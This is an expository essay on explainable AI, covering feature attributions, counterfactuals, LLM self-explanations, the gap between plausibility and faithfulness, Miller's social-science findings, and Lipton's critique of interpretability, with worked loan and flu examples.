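# Can people understand and evaluate AI explanations? Human-centred accounts of explanation and the critiques of Lipton and of Doshi-Velez and Kim

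## Kinds of explanation and three things asked of them

An explanation of an AI system answers, for a person, the question of why the system produced a certain output. People want one when a bank's software turns down a loan, when a hospital's software flags a scan, or when a chatbot gives advice that they mean to act on. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a large explanation component. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) dates the name "explainable AI" to about 2016. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton was already questioning the field that year, arguing that researchers used "interpretability", the name for the property they said they were after, to mean several different things. A year later Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim asked when a system needs explaining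 and how to test whether an explanation works.

### Trained models and why they are hard to read

In machine learning, a model is a formula that turns an input (such as facts about a loan applicant, the pixels of a photograph, or a passage of text) into an output (such as a score, a label, or more text). The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training, without anyone writing in the reasons for the outputs. Typically, a computer runs the formula on many past cases, compares the outputs with the known answers, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs match the answers more often.

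The following loan model is invented, and small enough to work by hand. It computes a score

S = 2 × income band − missed payments − 4 × (1 if the postcode is on a list, otherwise 0)

and approves the loan if S is at least 0. An applicant in income band 1, with one missed payment and a listed postcode, scores 2 − 1 − 4 = −3, so the model refuses the loan. Anyone who has the formula can see how much each fact counts.

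Neural networks, the models behind image recognition and chatbots, have far too many numbers for that. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe internal states made up of millions of interdependent variables. They think it is extremely hard to convey such a state to a layperson so that they can reason about what the system will do. A single number in the network doesn't have to represent anything like income or a postcode.

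Rudin and colleagues call a model a black box if its formula is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, is a black box of the second kind. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) infers from the documentation for COMPAS that people could read the model if the company published it, whereas publishing the parameters of a large neural network would not make it readable.

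### The main kinds of explanation

A model that is simple enough to read can serve as its own explanation. Rudin and colleagues print a points table that doctors can use to screen for sleep apnoea: 4 points for an age of 60 or more, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and minus 6 for being female. Patients who score above 1 go to a clinic for a test. A slim woman of 65 with high blood pressure scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she would be tested. Without high blood pressure, she would score −2 and would not be tested. The loan model has the same form.

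Such models can perform as well as more complex ones. Rudin gives an example with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each person. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models rather than on black boxes that are explained afterwards. Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and prior offences. She grants that it is much harder to define a readable model for photographs.

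Feature attributions give each part of an input a weight for its share in the output. In an example from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the attribution lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input with parts removed at random, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which the copies nearest the original count most. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

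L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f in the neighbourhood of the input, π sets what counts as the neighbourhood, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The term Ω is there for the reader's sake: a g with thousands of weights might imitate f better, but nobody could take it in. LIME's output is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produces it, apart from the computation that made the prediction. For the loan applicant no such procedure is necessary, since the formula gives the contributions directly: +2 for income, −1 for the missed payment, −4 for the postcode.

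A saliency map is a feature attribution for a picture. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how much a small change in each pixel would change the score for a label, and drew the results as an image. They expected the most influential pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to locate the object in a photograph. Such a map conveys little more than location. Rudin shows two maps of the same dog photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially alike. Rudin and colleagues compare the method to an estate agent who says that a house's price comes from its roof and back garden but will not say how.

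A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, run through the model to see whether the output also changes. A counterfactual explanation reports a change that would have altered the result. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. This kind of explanation doesn't require describing how the model works internally, and it can tell people what to do differently next time. One decision usually has several true counterfactual explanations, so whoever explains it must choose which to give.

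Some explanations point to similar cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built an image classifier that compares patches of a new photograph with patches from its training photographs and adds up the similarity scores. It labels one bird a clay-coloured sparrow partly because the bird's head resembles a stored clay-coloured sparrow's head (a score of 3.954) more than a stored Brewer's sparrow's head (1.447). The classifier uses these comparisons to compute the label, so the explanation is not post-hoc.

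Language models can also explain their answers in words. A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer. For example, a model asked whether a film review is favourable might answer "yes" and, when asked why, cite the word "delightful". *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes self-explanations that cite the words supporting the answer from those that offer a rewritten sentence for which the answer would be the opposite. These correspond to attributions and counterfactuals, except that the model writes them itself and no outside procedure computes them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes self-explanations as fluent and easy to obtain, and lists several studies that question whether they reflect how the model reached its answer.

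A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that some language models write before the final answer. For example, a model asked whether to lend to an applicant might write several lines about income and repayment history before answering "refuse". Readers often get a summary instead of the trace. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users of its o3 and o4-mini models see the trace only in summarised form. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to return the full trace from gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and run, and adds that the models OpenAI hosts will not offer this for now. A summary adds a second possible source of error, because the trace may misdescribe the computation and the summary may misdescribe the trace.

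### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose the applicant with the score of −3 asks the bank why it refused the loan, and two employees each draft a reply. Explanation A is "We refused the loan because you missed a payment." Explanation B is "We refused the loan because of your postcode." We can find out which is right by changing one fact in the formula, keeping the others the same, and computing S again.

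| Applicant | S | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in the application | 2 − 1 − 4 = −3 | refusal |
| No missed payment | 2 − 0 − 4 = −2 | refusal |
| Postcode not on the list | 2 − 1 − 0 = +1 | approval |
| Income band 3 | 6 − 1 − 4 = +1 | approval |

B is true, but A sounds better, because lenders are known to care about missed payments and a postcode looks like an arbitrary reason to refuse someone. A is false because the model would have refused the same person with a clean record. The missed payment did lower the applicant's score by a point, so a full list of contributions would include it, but that point didn't change the decision.

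### Understanding, truth and help

The two drafts raise three questions that are easily confused: whether the reader understands the explanation, whether it is true of the system, and whether it helps the reader decide whether to accept or reject the output. Draft A is easy to understand but is not true of the system. It probably does not help the reader judge the output either, since a loan officer who reads it has no reason to look at the case again, whereas B would prompt the officer to ask what the list of postcodes is for.

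Two technical terms describe the difference between A and B. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often measure one and report it as the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual basis. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. Plausibility also differs from being understood, since the applicant can understand B completely and refuse to believe it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince people of a prediction, whether or not the model was right.

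The same gap appears in measurements on language models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text to reverse their own decision, and counted a self-explanation as faithful if the edit did reverse it. Explanation A would fail that test. One prompt, which steered the models with rationales, produced edits that were smaller and closer to the evidence people pick out, but less faithful.

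An explanation can be true and still fail on understanding. A printout of every parameter in a neural network is accurate but doesn't help anyone understand the network. Martens and colleagues give a milder example, in which a rejected applicant with no technical training receives a table of SHAP values (a widely used form of feature attribution). Rudin argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity to a model would be the model itself, so if nobody can read the model, any explanation people can read must leave something out or get something wrong. The loan formula avoids this problem only because it is so short.

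An explanation that is true and understood may not help the applicant either. The last row of the table supports a third reply: "In income band 3 you would have got the loan." This is true and the applicant will understand it, but it does not mention the postcode. Martens and colleagues call such explanations cherry-picked. In their example, a bank tells a woman that a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan would together have won approval, but does not tell her that being male would have been enough. They also distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. B explains only the system's decision. The refusal may be a sound prediction, however unfair it looks, if people at the listed postcodes do default more often, or it may be a mistake if the list is out of date. The applicant cannot tell which from B alone.

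More surprisingly, a false explanation can help. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its output, but it picks content words at random when the output is correct and punctuation marks at random when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they accept outputs with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others. Yet every highlight is false, since none of the highlighted words or marks affected the output. The case is extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will improve people's decisions, whether or not the explanation is faithful. Better decisions in a study therefore do not show that the explanations were true.

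Sometimes one explanation does well on all three questions. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it predicted "wolf" whenever the background was snowy or light. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who all had some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each image that had contributed to the label, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same people answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change. They were also judging whether the classifier would work in general, which is easier than judging whether its label for a single photograph is right. The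 researchers could be confident that the explanation was true because they had planted the fault themselves.

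## What people count as a good explanation

Explanation A, which cites the missed payment, sounds better than explanation B, although only B is true of the loan model. Philosophers and psychologists have studied for decades why some explanations sound right and others don't. To bring their work to computer scientists, Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 250 publications in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and drew four findings from them. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect one or two causes, chosen in predictably biased ways, rather than the whole list. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. And they explain things to each other in conversation, so a good answer depends on what the listener already believes.

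Miller complains that most research on explainable AI relies on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He and his colleagues had found that a small sample of papers in the field typically did not build on the social sciences. He argues that the people who understand a model best are in the wrong position to judge whether an explanation would be useful to a layperson.

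He also separates attribution, which is finding the causes of an output, from explanation, which also involves selecting the causes relevant to someone's question and communicating them to that person. For the loan applicant, the list of contributions (+2, −1, −4) is an attribution, and each draft reply is an attempt at an explanation. Miller thinks attribution is often the easiest part, because the causes are in the program. That is true of the loan formula but seems too optimistic for a neural network, where nobody can simply read off the causes.

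### Fact and foil

Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the questioner had in mind the "foil", terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Zachary Lipton who wrote the 2016 critique). One of Miller's examples is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" is good if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but bad if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason for that too. Peter Lipton's rule is to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil, so a good answer uses only the differences between the two cases.

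Suppose the refused applicant knows three customers whose loans the same model approved.

| Customer | Score | What differs from the applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colleague: income band 1, one missed payment, unlisted postcode | 2 − 1 − 0 = +1 | postcode |
| Brother: income band 3, one missed payment, listed postcode | 6 − 1 − 4 = +1 | income |
| Neighbour: income band 2, no missed payments, listed postcode | 4 − 0 − 4 = 0 | income and missed payment |

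If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and not her colleague, the right reply is "Your postcode is on our list and your colleague's is not." If she asks why it refused her and not her brother, who lives in the same house, the right reply is "Your brother earns more." Both replies are true of the same refusal. The comparison with the neighbour needs two causes, the higher income and the clean record, because neither would have been enough by itself. With only the higher income the applicant would have scored −1, and with only the clean record −2. For the same reason, no foil makes explanation A correct as it stands.

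What the applicant learns therefore depends heavily on the foil. A bank that doesn't want to discuss postcodes can answer the question about the brother even if she asked a different one. People also tend not to state the foil, and Miller admits that getting it from them may be difficult or even infeasible. It doesn't help to read "Why did you refuse me?" as "Why did you refuse me rather than not refuse me?", because a full answer would have to list every cause. He suggests that a system could use the normal case as the foil, which for a loan might be a typical customer who got one. When people do state a foil, they also show which part of the system they don't understand.

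Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think people want the whole chain of events when they are merely curious, and ask for a contrast when something has surprised them. Experimental evidence also counts against the crossing-out rule. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that even when a question sets up a contrast, people prefer an explanation that names several causes which together suffice for the effect. In the colleague example, they would presumably prefer "your income is low and your postcode is on our list" to the postcode alone, even though the colleague's income is just as low.

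### Which causes people pick

People give, and want to hear, only a few of an event's causes. The psychologist Denis Hilton diagrammed the causal chain in a story about a car accident. The story was only a few paragraphs long, but the chain contained over 20 events and 30 causes. Miller reviews experiments on which causes people mention.

People tend to explain an event by whatever was abnormal about it. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 partly because of faulty seals and partly because there was oxygen in the air, but only the seals sound like an explanation, since there is oxygen at every shuttle launch. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a story in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car and kills him, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". People who had read that Mr Jones took an unusual route home tended to change the route,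 while those who had read that he left early tended to change the time. People asked to imagine themselves in the teenager's family more often changed something the teenager did.

People also prefer causes that somebody could have controlled. In an experiment by Girotto and colleagues, participants read about Mr Bianchi, whose wife died after he got home late and found her unconscious. He had been delayed by a stop at a bar and by three things outside his control, such as abnormal traffic. Participants overwhelmingly chose to undo the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. People also prefer explanations that cite deliberate acts over those that cite accidents. When Hilton and colleagues described a crash on an icy road, people thought someone spraying the road on purpose explained it better than someone spilling water or a storm.

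Breaking a rule has a similar effect. Samland and Waldmann described a department where only assistants are allowed to take pens from the cupboard. A professor and an assistant each take one, and the pens run out. Participants gave the professor's act a causal rating more than three times as high as the assistant's, though both had done the same thing. The difference nearly disappeared when breaking a rule had a good result. People seem to interpret questions about causes partly as questions about blame.

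This may be why explanation A sounds better. Missing a payment is something the applicant did, could perhaps have avoided, and was supposed to avoid. Hardly any of this applies to having a certain postcode, although the postcode had a larger effect on the result. The habits Miller describes come from explaining what people do, but the loan formula doesn't take blame into account.

### Causes and statistics

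Miller's example for his third finding is a student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam. Hearing that most students scored around 50% won't satisfy her. It would be better to tell her why they did, and better still why she did. Truth still matters to Miller, but he holds that the best explanation need not be the most certain one. The seals, for example, explain the Challenger explosion better than oxygen does, although oxygen was a known cause and the seals only a likely one.

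People's preference for causal explanations is a problem for machine learning, because training fits a model to statistical patterns. If a loan applicant asks why her postcode matters, the honest answer may be that people in certain postcodes, including hers, defaulted more often in past records. Possibly nobody knows why. An answer that gave a cause, such as a nearby factory closing, would satisfy her more but might be made up.

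### Explaining to somebody

Miller's fourth finding draws on Hilton, who treats explanation as a conversation that follows the philosopher Paul Grice's rules. Grice held that speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. An explainer who follows these rules has to guess what the listener already knows, leave that out, and supply the missing cause.

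Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight. Participants had to explain the assault to a partner. Some heard that the partner already knew about George himself, and others that the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants picked causes they thought the partner had not heard of. A bank would also have to fit its explanation to what the listener knows. A loan officer who knows about the list needs only the words "listed postcode", while the applicant first has to learn that the list exists.

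Irrelevant details can also mislead people. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student named David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant details about David made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later study when participants were told that the details had come up at random, so people had apparently assumed that anything a speaker mentions matters. A reader given twenty feature weights may well assume that all twenty matter.

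### What philosophers have required of an explanation

In the 1940s, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim described an explanation as a deduction of an event from general laws and particular facts. The loan refusal can be fully explained this way. The model refuses every score below 0, and this applicant's facts give −3, so the model refuses her. But the deduction doesn't single out any of her facts, and it is the same whatever foil she has in mind. Miller reports that most researchers no longer accept deductive accounts as a theory of everyday explanation. That judgement is about how people talk, so a deduction might still give them more information than the answers they prefer.

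Causal accounts ask for less. For the philosopher David Lewis, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Many theories of causation then rest on a counterfactual test: C caused E if E would not have happened without C. The four rows of scores for explanations A and B applied that test. Chockler and Halpern turned it into a matter of degree. They give a cause a responsibility of

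1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other facts that one would have to change before the outcome turned on that cause. For the postcode N is 0, because taking it off the list reverses the refusal at once, and its responsibility is 1. The missed payment matters only if the applicant is first moved to income band 2, where she scores −1 with it and 0 without it. So N is 1 and its responsibility is ½. Gerstenberg and Lagnado had teams play a game of counting triangles and then rate how responsible each player was for the result, and this formula predicted the ratings better than a plain counterfactual test did. By this measure explanation A names a lesser cause and leaves out a greater one.

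Under mechanistic accounts, a good explanation also describes how the cause brought about the effect. In her 2016 review *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reports that people rate "Q because P" more highly when they can see a possible mechanism linking P to Q.

Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic account, from 1980, defines explanation partly in terms of the person asking. A why-question has a topic, a set of alternatives to it (Miller's foils), and a standard of relevance that determines what sort of answer would do. That standard differs between a customer who wants to know how the formula reached −3 and a regulator who wants to know what the list of postcodes is for. Miller quotes an older illustration by the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to a negligent driver,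 a carriage-builder to the brakes, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning, and all of them may be right. On this view, which explanation of the loan refusal is best depends on the question someone is asking, though the answer still has to be true.

### Simplicity, breadth and coherence

Paul Thagard, a philosopher, proposed seven principles for how well an explanation fits the evidence and what a person already believes. Other things being equal, people should also prefer an explanation that assumes less and one that explains more. Read and Marcus-Newhall tested this with a story about Cheryl, who is tired, has gained weight and feels sick. Participants preferred "she is pregnant" to the combination of a virus, mononucleosis and a lack of exercise. But one condition may be more probable than three at once, so the result doesn't show that people value simplicity for its own sake.

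In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) invented a planet with 750 aliens to separate simplicity from probability. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

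In her second experiment, 144 students also learned how many aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 of the 750 aliens, a probability of about 0.067. The numbers for the other two diseases varied between eight groups of 18 students. In one group, 268 aliens had the second disease and 280 had the third, so the probability of having both was 268/750 × 280/750, or about 0.133, twice that of the single disease. Overall, 71% of the students chose the single disease. Over a third chose it even when the pair was ten times as probable.

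The students took account of the numbers, since fewer chose the single disease as it became less probable. Lombrozo's analysis suggests that they weighed the numbers about correctly but started out believing that the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the complex one. Most (69%) could do the multiplication when she set it as a separate problem, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the pair of diseases.

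Later work found limits to the preference for simple explanations. In another experiment, Lombrozo found that it gives way once people have unambiguous information about the probabilities. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* reports that breadth strongly affected how probable people thought an explanation was, while simplicity had little or no effect, perhaps because the researchers had stated the joint probability outright. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found a strong preference for one cause over two when there were two independent effects to explain, a modest preference when either explanation accounted for a single effect, and a reversal under another causal structure. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* found that people minimise the number of unexplained causes, not the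 total number of causes. For example, they prefer to explain fatigue and weight loss by insomnia and a poor appetite that were both caused by depression, rather than by insomnia and a poor appetite with no stated cause.

### Whether the preferences lead to true explanations

There are decent reasons to think that preferring simple, broad explanations often serves people well. A complicated hypothesis can fit accidents in the data and then predict new cases badly, so statisticians have good grounds for favouring simpler ones in advance. Looking for broad explanations can also help people learn. In an experiment that Lombrozo reviews, participants studied eight figures labelled "glorp" or "drent". Body shape sorted six of them correctly, and foot shape sorted all eight. Participants asked to explain each label were more likely to notice the feet than those who described the figures or thought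 aloud. In another study, schoolchildren who explained a text on the circulatory system to themselves did better on a test than children who read it twice, although many of their explanations were wrong.

The same habits mislead people when there is no simple pattern to find. In a similar task where no simple rule covered every case, participants who were explaining learned more slowly and made more mistakes. In the alien experiments, people who had chosen an improbable simple explanation later overestimated how common the disease it involved was, so the choice had altered their memory of the evidence. Explanations can also appeal to people for reasons unrelated to their merits. Irrelevant neuroscience makes bad psychological explanations seem less bad to non-experts, and irrelevant mathematics makes a scientific abstract seem better.

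People's preferences for explanations that are simple and fit their existing beliefs seem less reliable as guides to the truth when the explanations are of AI systems. Nothing in the training of a large network ensures that each output has only one or two causes, so there is much less reason to expect a simple explanation. Fit with existing beliefs is an even worse guide, and may not be evidence of a system's reasons at all. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to mistake snow for a sign of wolves, so the true explanation of its labels is not what people would expect of a wolf detector. People most need explanations when a model has learned something unexpected, and in those cases a preference for the familiar makes them less likely to accept the true one.

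A useful explanation can also be untrue, depending on who is supposed to benefit. Miller remarks that if the purpose is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes serve better than the true cause, though he notes that the explainer and the listener then have different goals. A bank could use this argument to defend explanation A. It is safer to use his findings to choose among causes that someone has already checked, by identifying the foil, leaving out what the listener already knows, and keeping the explanation short.

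### What people prefer from AI systems

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people want AI explanations to be contrastive and selective. Each of 698 people in the United States read one of six scenarios, such as an AI system refusing a loan or recommending films, and ranked six explanations. The "complete" explanation listed all the relevant facts. In the loan scenario, a counterfactual explanation was that the applicant could have had the loan with a job and an income above $40,000. Others compared her with a successful customer, herself two years earlier when she got a loan, or similar customers the bank had also refused.

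On average, people ranked the complete explanation highest for being sufficient, understandable, useful and trustworthy, and liked it best overall, even though they found it harder to tell which of its facts were important. The exception was the loan refusal, for which the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful customer were the most popular. For a driving app that predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the user's normal journey did about as well as the complete explanation.

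Earlier studies that Ahn and colleagues cite also conflict. Contrastive explanations improved people's decisions in an emotion-recognition task, but in another study they failed to calibrate people's trust in the system. Detailed explanations won more trust in some studies of medical diagnosis and led to over-reliance in another. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ahn and colleagues recorded preferences, in early 2022, and participants didn't have to use the explanations for anything. The researchers wrote the scenarios with advice from experts, so there was no working model that an explanation could describe correctly or incorrectly. Their complete explanation of the loan refusal was also a single long sentence. A complete account of a neural network would be very different, so the success of theirs is weak evidence against selecting causes.

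The participants' comments are more directly relevant to truth. Of the 698, 135 judged explanations by the particular facts they mentioned. In the loan scenario, they were confident that employment and income were the facts that mattered, and one wrote that no other reason did. Across the loan and film scenarios, 32 people objected to facts such as gender, age or marital status as unnecessary or irrelevant. They were saying what a system should use, and had no way of knowing what it did use. They would probably have objected in the same way to an explanation that truthfully cited a postcode.

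Kulesza and colleagues, whose study Miller describes, measured understanding as well as preference. They gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether the explanation was correct) and completeness (whether it covered all the causes), then asked them why the system had recommended each song. People understood the system best when explanations were both sound and complete, but these took more effort to read. Completeness helped more than soundness did. People liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when given these, which is a reason for caution about using Miller's second finding to justify naming only one cause.

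## Lipton's argument that interpretability is several different things

Machine-learning researchers often called a model "interpretable" without saying what they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considered whether they shared a definition that nobody had managed to write down or whether the word had no settled meaning. His reading of the literature suggested the second. If so, claims about interpretability only sounded scientific.

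Lipton was particularly interested in the claim that linear models are interpretable and therefore preferable to deep neural networks. A linear model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as the loan formula does, while a deep network passes its inputs through many layers of calculation.

Lipton's argument is roughly that people ask for interpretability when they want something from a model that its test score doesn't measure. They want different things, and researchers use the word for different properties, so a property that meets one person's need may not meet another's. If someone claims that a model is interpretable without specifying which property they mean, nobody can know what the model offers or check the claim.

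### Why a good test score is not enough

Researchers usually judge a model that learns from labelled cases by comparing its predictions on new cases with the right answers, which they can do without understanding how the model works. Lipton infers that people who also ask for an interpretation must want something this comparison doesn't measure. An employer, for example, wants a hiring model to pick productive people but also to act ethically and legally, and nobody knows how to express ethics as a number that training can maximise. Medical researchers may want to know what causes a disease, but a model can predict the disease well from correlations alone.

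Lipton's clearest case is a model described by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. This was correct for the hospital records, because doctors had treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively and fewer of them had died. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would get less aggressive care, and the prediction would stop being true. A test on past patients wouldn't reveal the problem, since those with asthma had received the extra care. A doctor who saw that the model subtracted risk for asthma would probably notice the problem immediately.

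Asthma, like the snow in the wolf photographs, really did influence the model's predictions but seems like a bad reason for them, so explanations chosen to convince doctors might have left it out.

A demand for interpretability doesn't prove that the test score leaves something out. Lipton himself mentions that a person might feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if understanding it served no obvious purpose.

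### What people want

Lipton finds five things that researchers hope to get from interpretability, starting with trust, which is ambiguous. If trusting a model means being confident that it is accurate, a good test score should be enough. But someone may trust a model to forecast crime accurately and still not trust it to account for racial bias in its data, or for the effect of its own forecasts on where the police go. Trust can also mean being willing to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If it makes mistakes only where people also make them, letting it decide should not lead to worse decisions, but if it fails on cases that people find easy, someone should keep supervising it.

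Another aim is to learn about causes. A model might reveal a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, which scientists could then investigate by experiment. The association alone doesn't prove that one causes the other, because some unobserved factor may cause both.

Lipton uses "transferability" to mean a model's ability to work under conditions unlike those in its training data. The pneumonia model lacks it, and credit scores may too. The American company FICO builds its scoring models with logistic regression, a kind of linear model, partly because it is interpretable. Yet customers can improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which lowers their debt ratio without making them better able to repay. A formula that is easy to read helps both customers who want to know how to get a loan and those who want to game the score.

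People may also want more information than the output contains. Lipton's analogy is a PhD student asking her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser names a conference without giving any reason, she can't combine the answer with what she already knows. A few similar past cases may give a doctor this kind of information even if they don't show how the model works.

Finally, people want decisions to be fair. Courts use scores that predict reoffending, and high accuracy doesn't show that a score is free of racial discrimination. The similar cases that help the doctor wouldn't show this either.

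### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton divides the properties said to make a model interpretable into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can learn from it. He admits the division isn't absolute. He separates transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. The loan formula qualifies easily. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks the limits of human thought leave room for disagreement over only a few orders of magnitude. Decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions, complicate the definition because a person can follow a single case through a tree that is too large to hold in mind. A tree with 20 questions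 in a row can have over a million endpoints.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In the loan formula, the number 4 is how much a listed postcode lowers an applicant's score. A model that uses anonymous or heavily processed inputs isn't decomposable, however short its formula.

Lipton warns that even meaningful weights can mislead. In his example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination could be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age or a weak immune system. The following invented numbers illustrate this.

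| Caught flu | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 65 | 96 of 800 (12%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| 65 or under | 4 of 200 (2%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |

A model that has only vaccination to go on would learn

risk = 7% + 3% × (1 if vaccinated, otherwise 0)

whereas a model that also includes age would learn

risk = 5% − 3% × (1 if vaccinated, otherwise 0) + 10% × (1 if over 65, otherwise 0)

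In each age group, vaccinated people caught flu less often, but most of them were old, and old people are at greater risk. Both formulas describe the data correctly and are easy to read. "The model raised your risk because you were vaccinated" would be a faithful explanation of an output from the shorter formula, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it as a fact about vaccines. So decomposability doesn't guarantee the insight into causes that many people want from it.

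Algorithmic transparency means understanding how training behaves. For a linear model, training provably settles on a unique solution, even on unseen data, which is reassuring if a company plans to retrain the model automatically. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee this for deep networks. This kind of transparency doesn't help the loan applicant, who wants to know about one decision.

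### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Post-hoc explanations often don't show how a model works, but they can still be useful, and developers can add them to a complex model without making it less accurate. Lipton describes four kinds: text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example.

As an example of explanation through text, Lipton cites Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec, who trained a model to predict customers' product ratings together with a linked model that found topics in the customers' reviews. They could then explain a recommendation by listing the most common words in the topics that matched the customer and the product.

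Visualisation means making pictures of what a model has learned. Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues altered images so that chosen parts of an image classifier responded more strongly to them. Dog faces appeared all over the images, probably because the training set contained so many animals. The altered images give a clue to what the classifier has learned in general, but don't explain why it gave a particular image its label.

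Local explanations, such as saliency maps and LIME, describe how a model's output depends on its input near one particular case. Lipton cautions that changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map. By contrast, the weights of a linear model are the same for every input.

An explanation by example cites the cases that the model treats as most similar to the one being explained. After training a network to classify tumours, a researcher can show the doctor the earlier tumours whose representations in the network are closest to that of a new one. Doctors also cite case studies to justify a treatment.

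### The agent and the explainer

One of Lipton's examples of a text explanation deserves a closer look, because it shows how an explanation can be convincing without being true. Samantha Krening and colleagues proposed a system with two models, an agent that acts and an explainer that puts its strategy into words. Training adjusts the agent to get as much reward as it can, with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, it maximises the average value of

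r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The explainer learns from sentences in which human players had explained what they were doing. Its input is h, the agent's internal representation of the situation, and training adjusts it to make the human sentences as probable as possible. It maximises

log q(e₁ | h₁) + log q(e₂ | h₂) + …

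where e₁, e₂ and so on are the human sentences and q(e | h) is the probability that the explainer gives to sentence e in situation h. The sum is high when the explainer's sentences resemble what a human player would say. The agent's reasons for its moves don't come into it.

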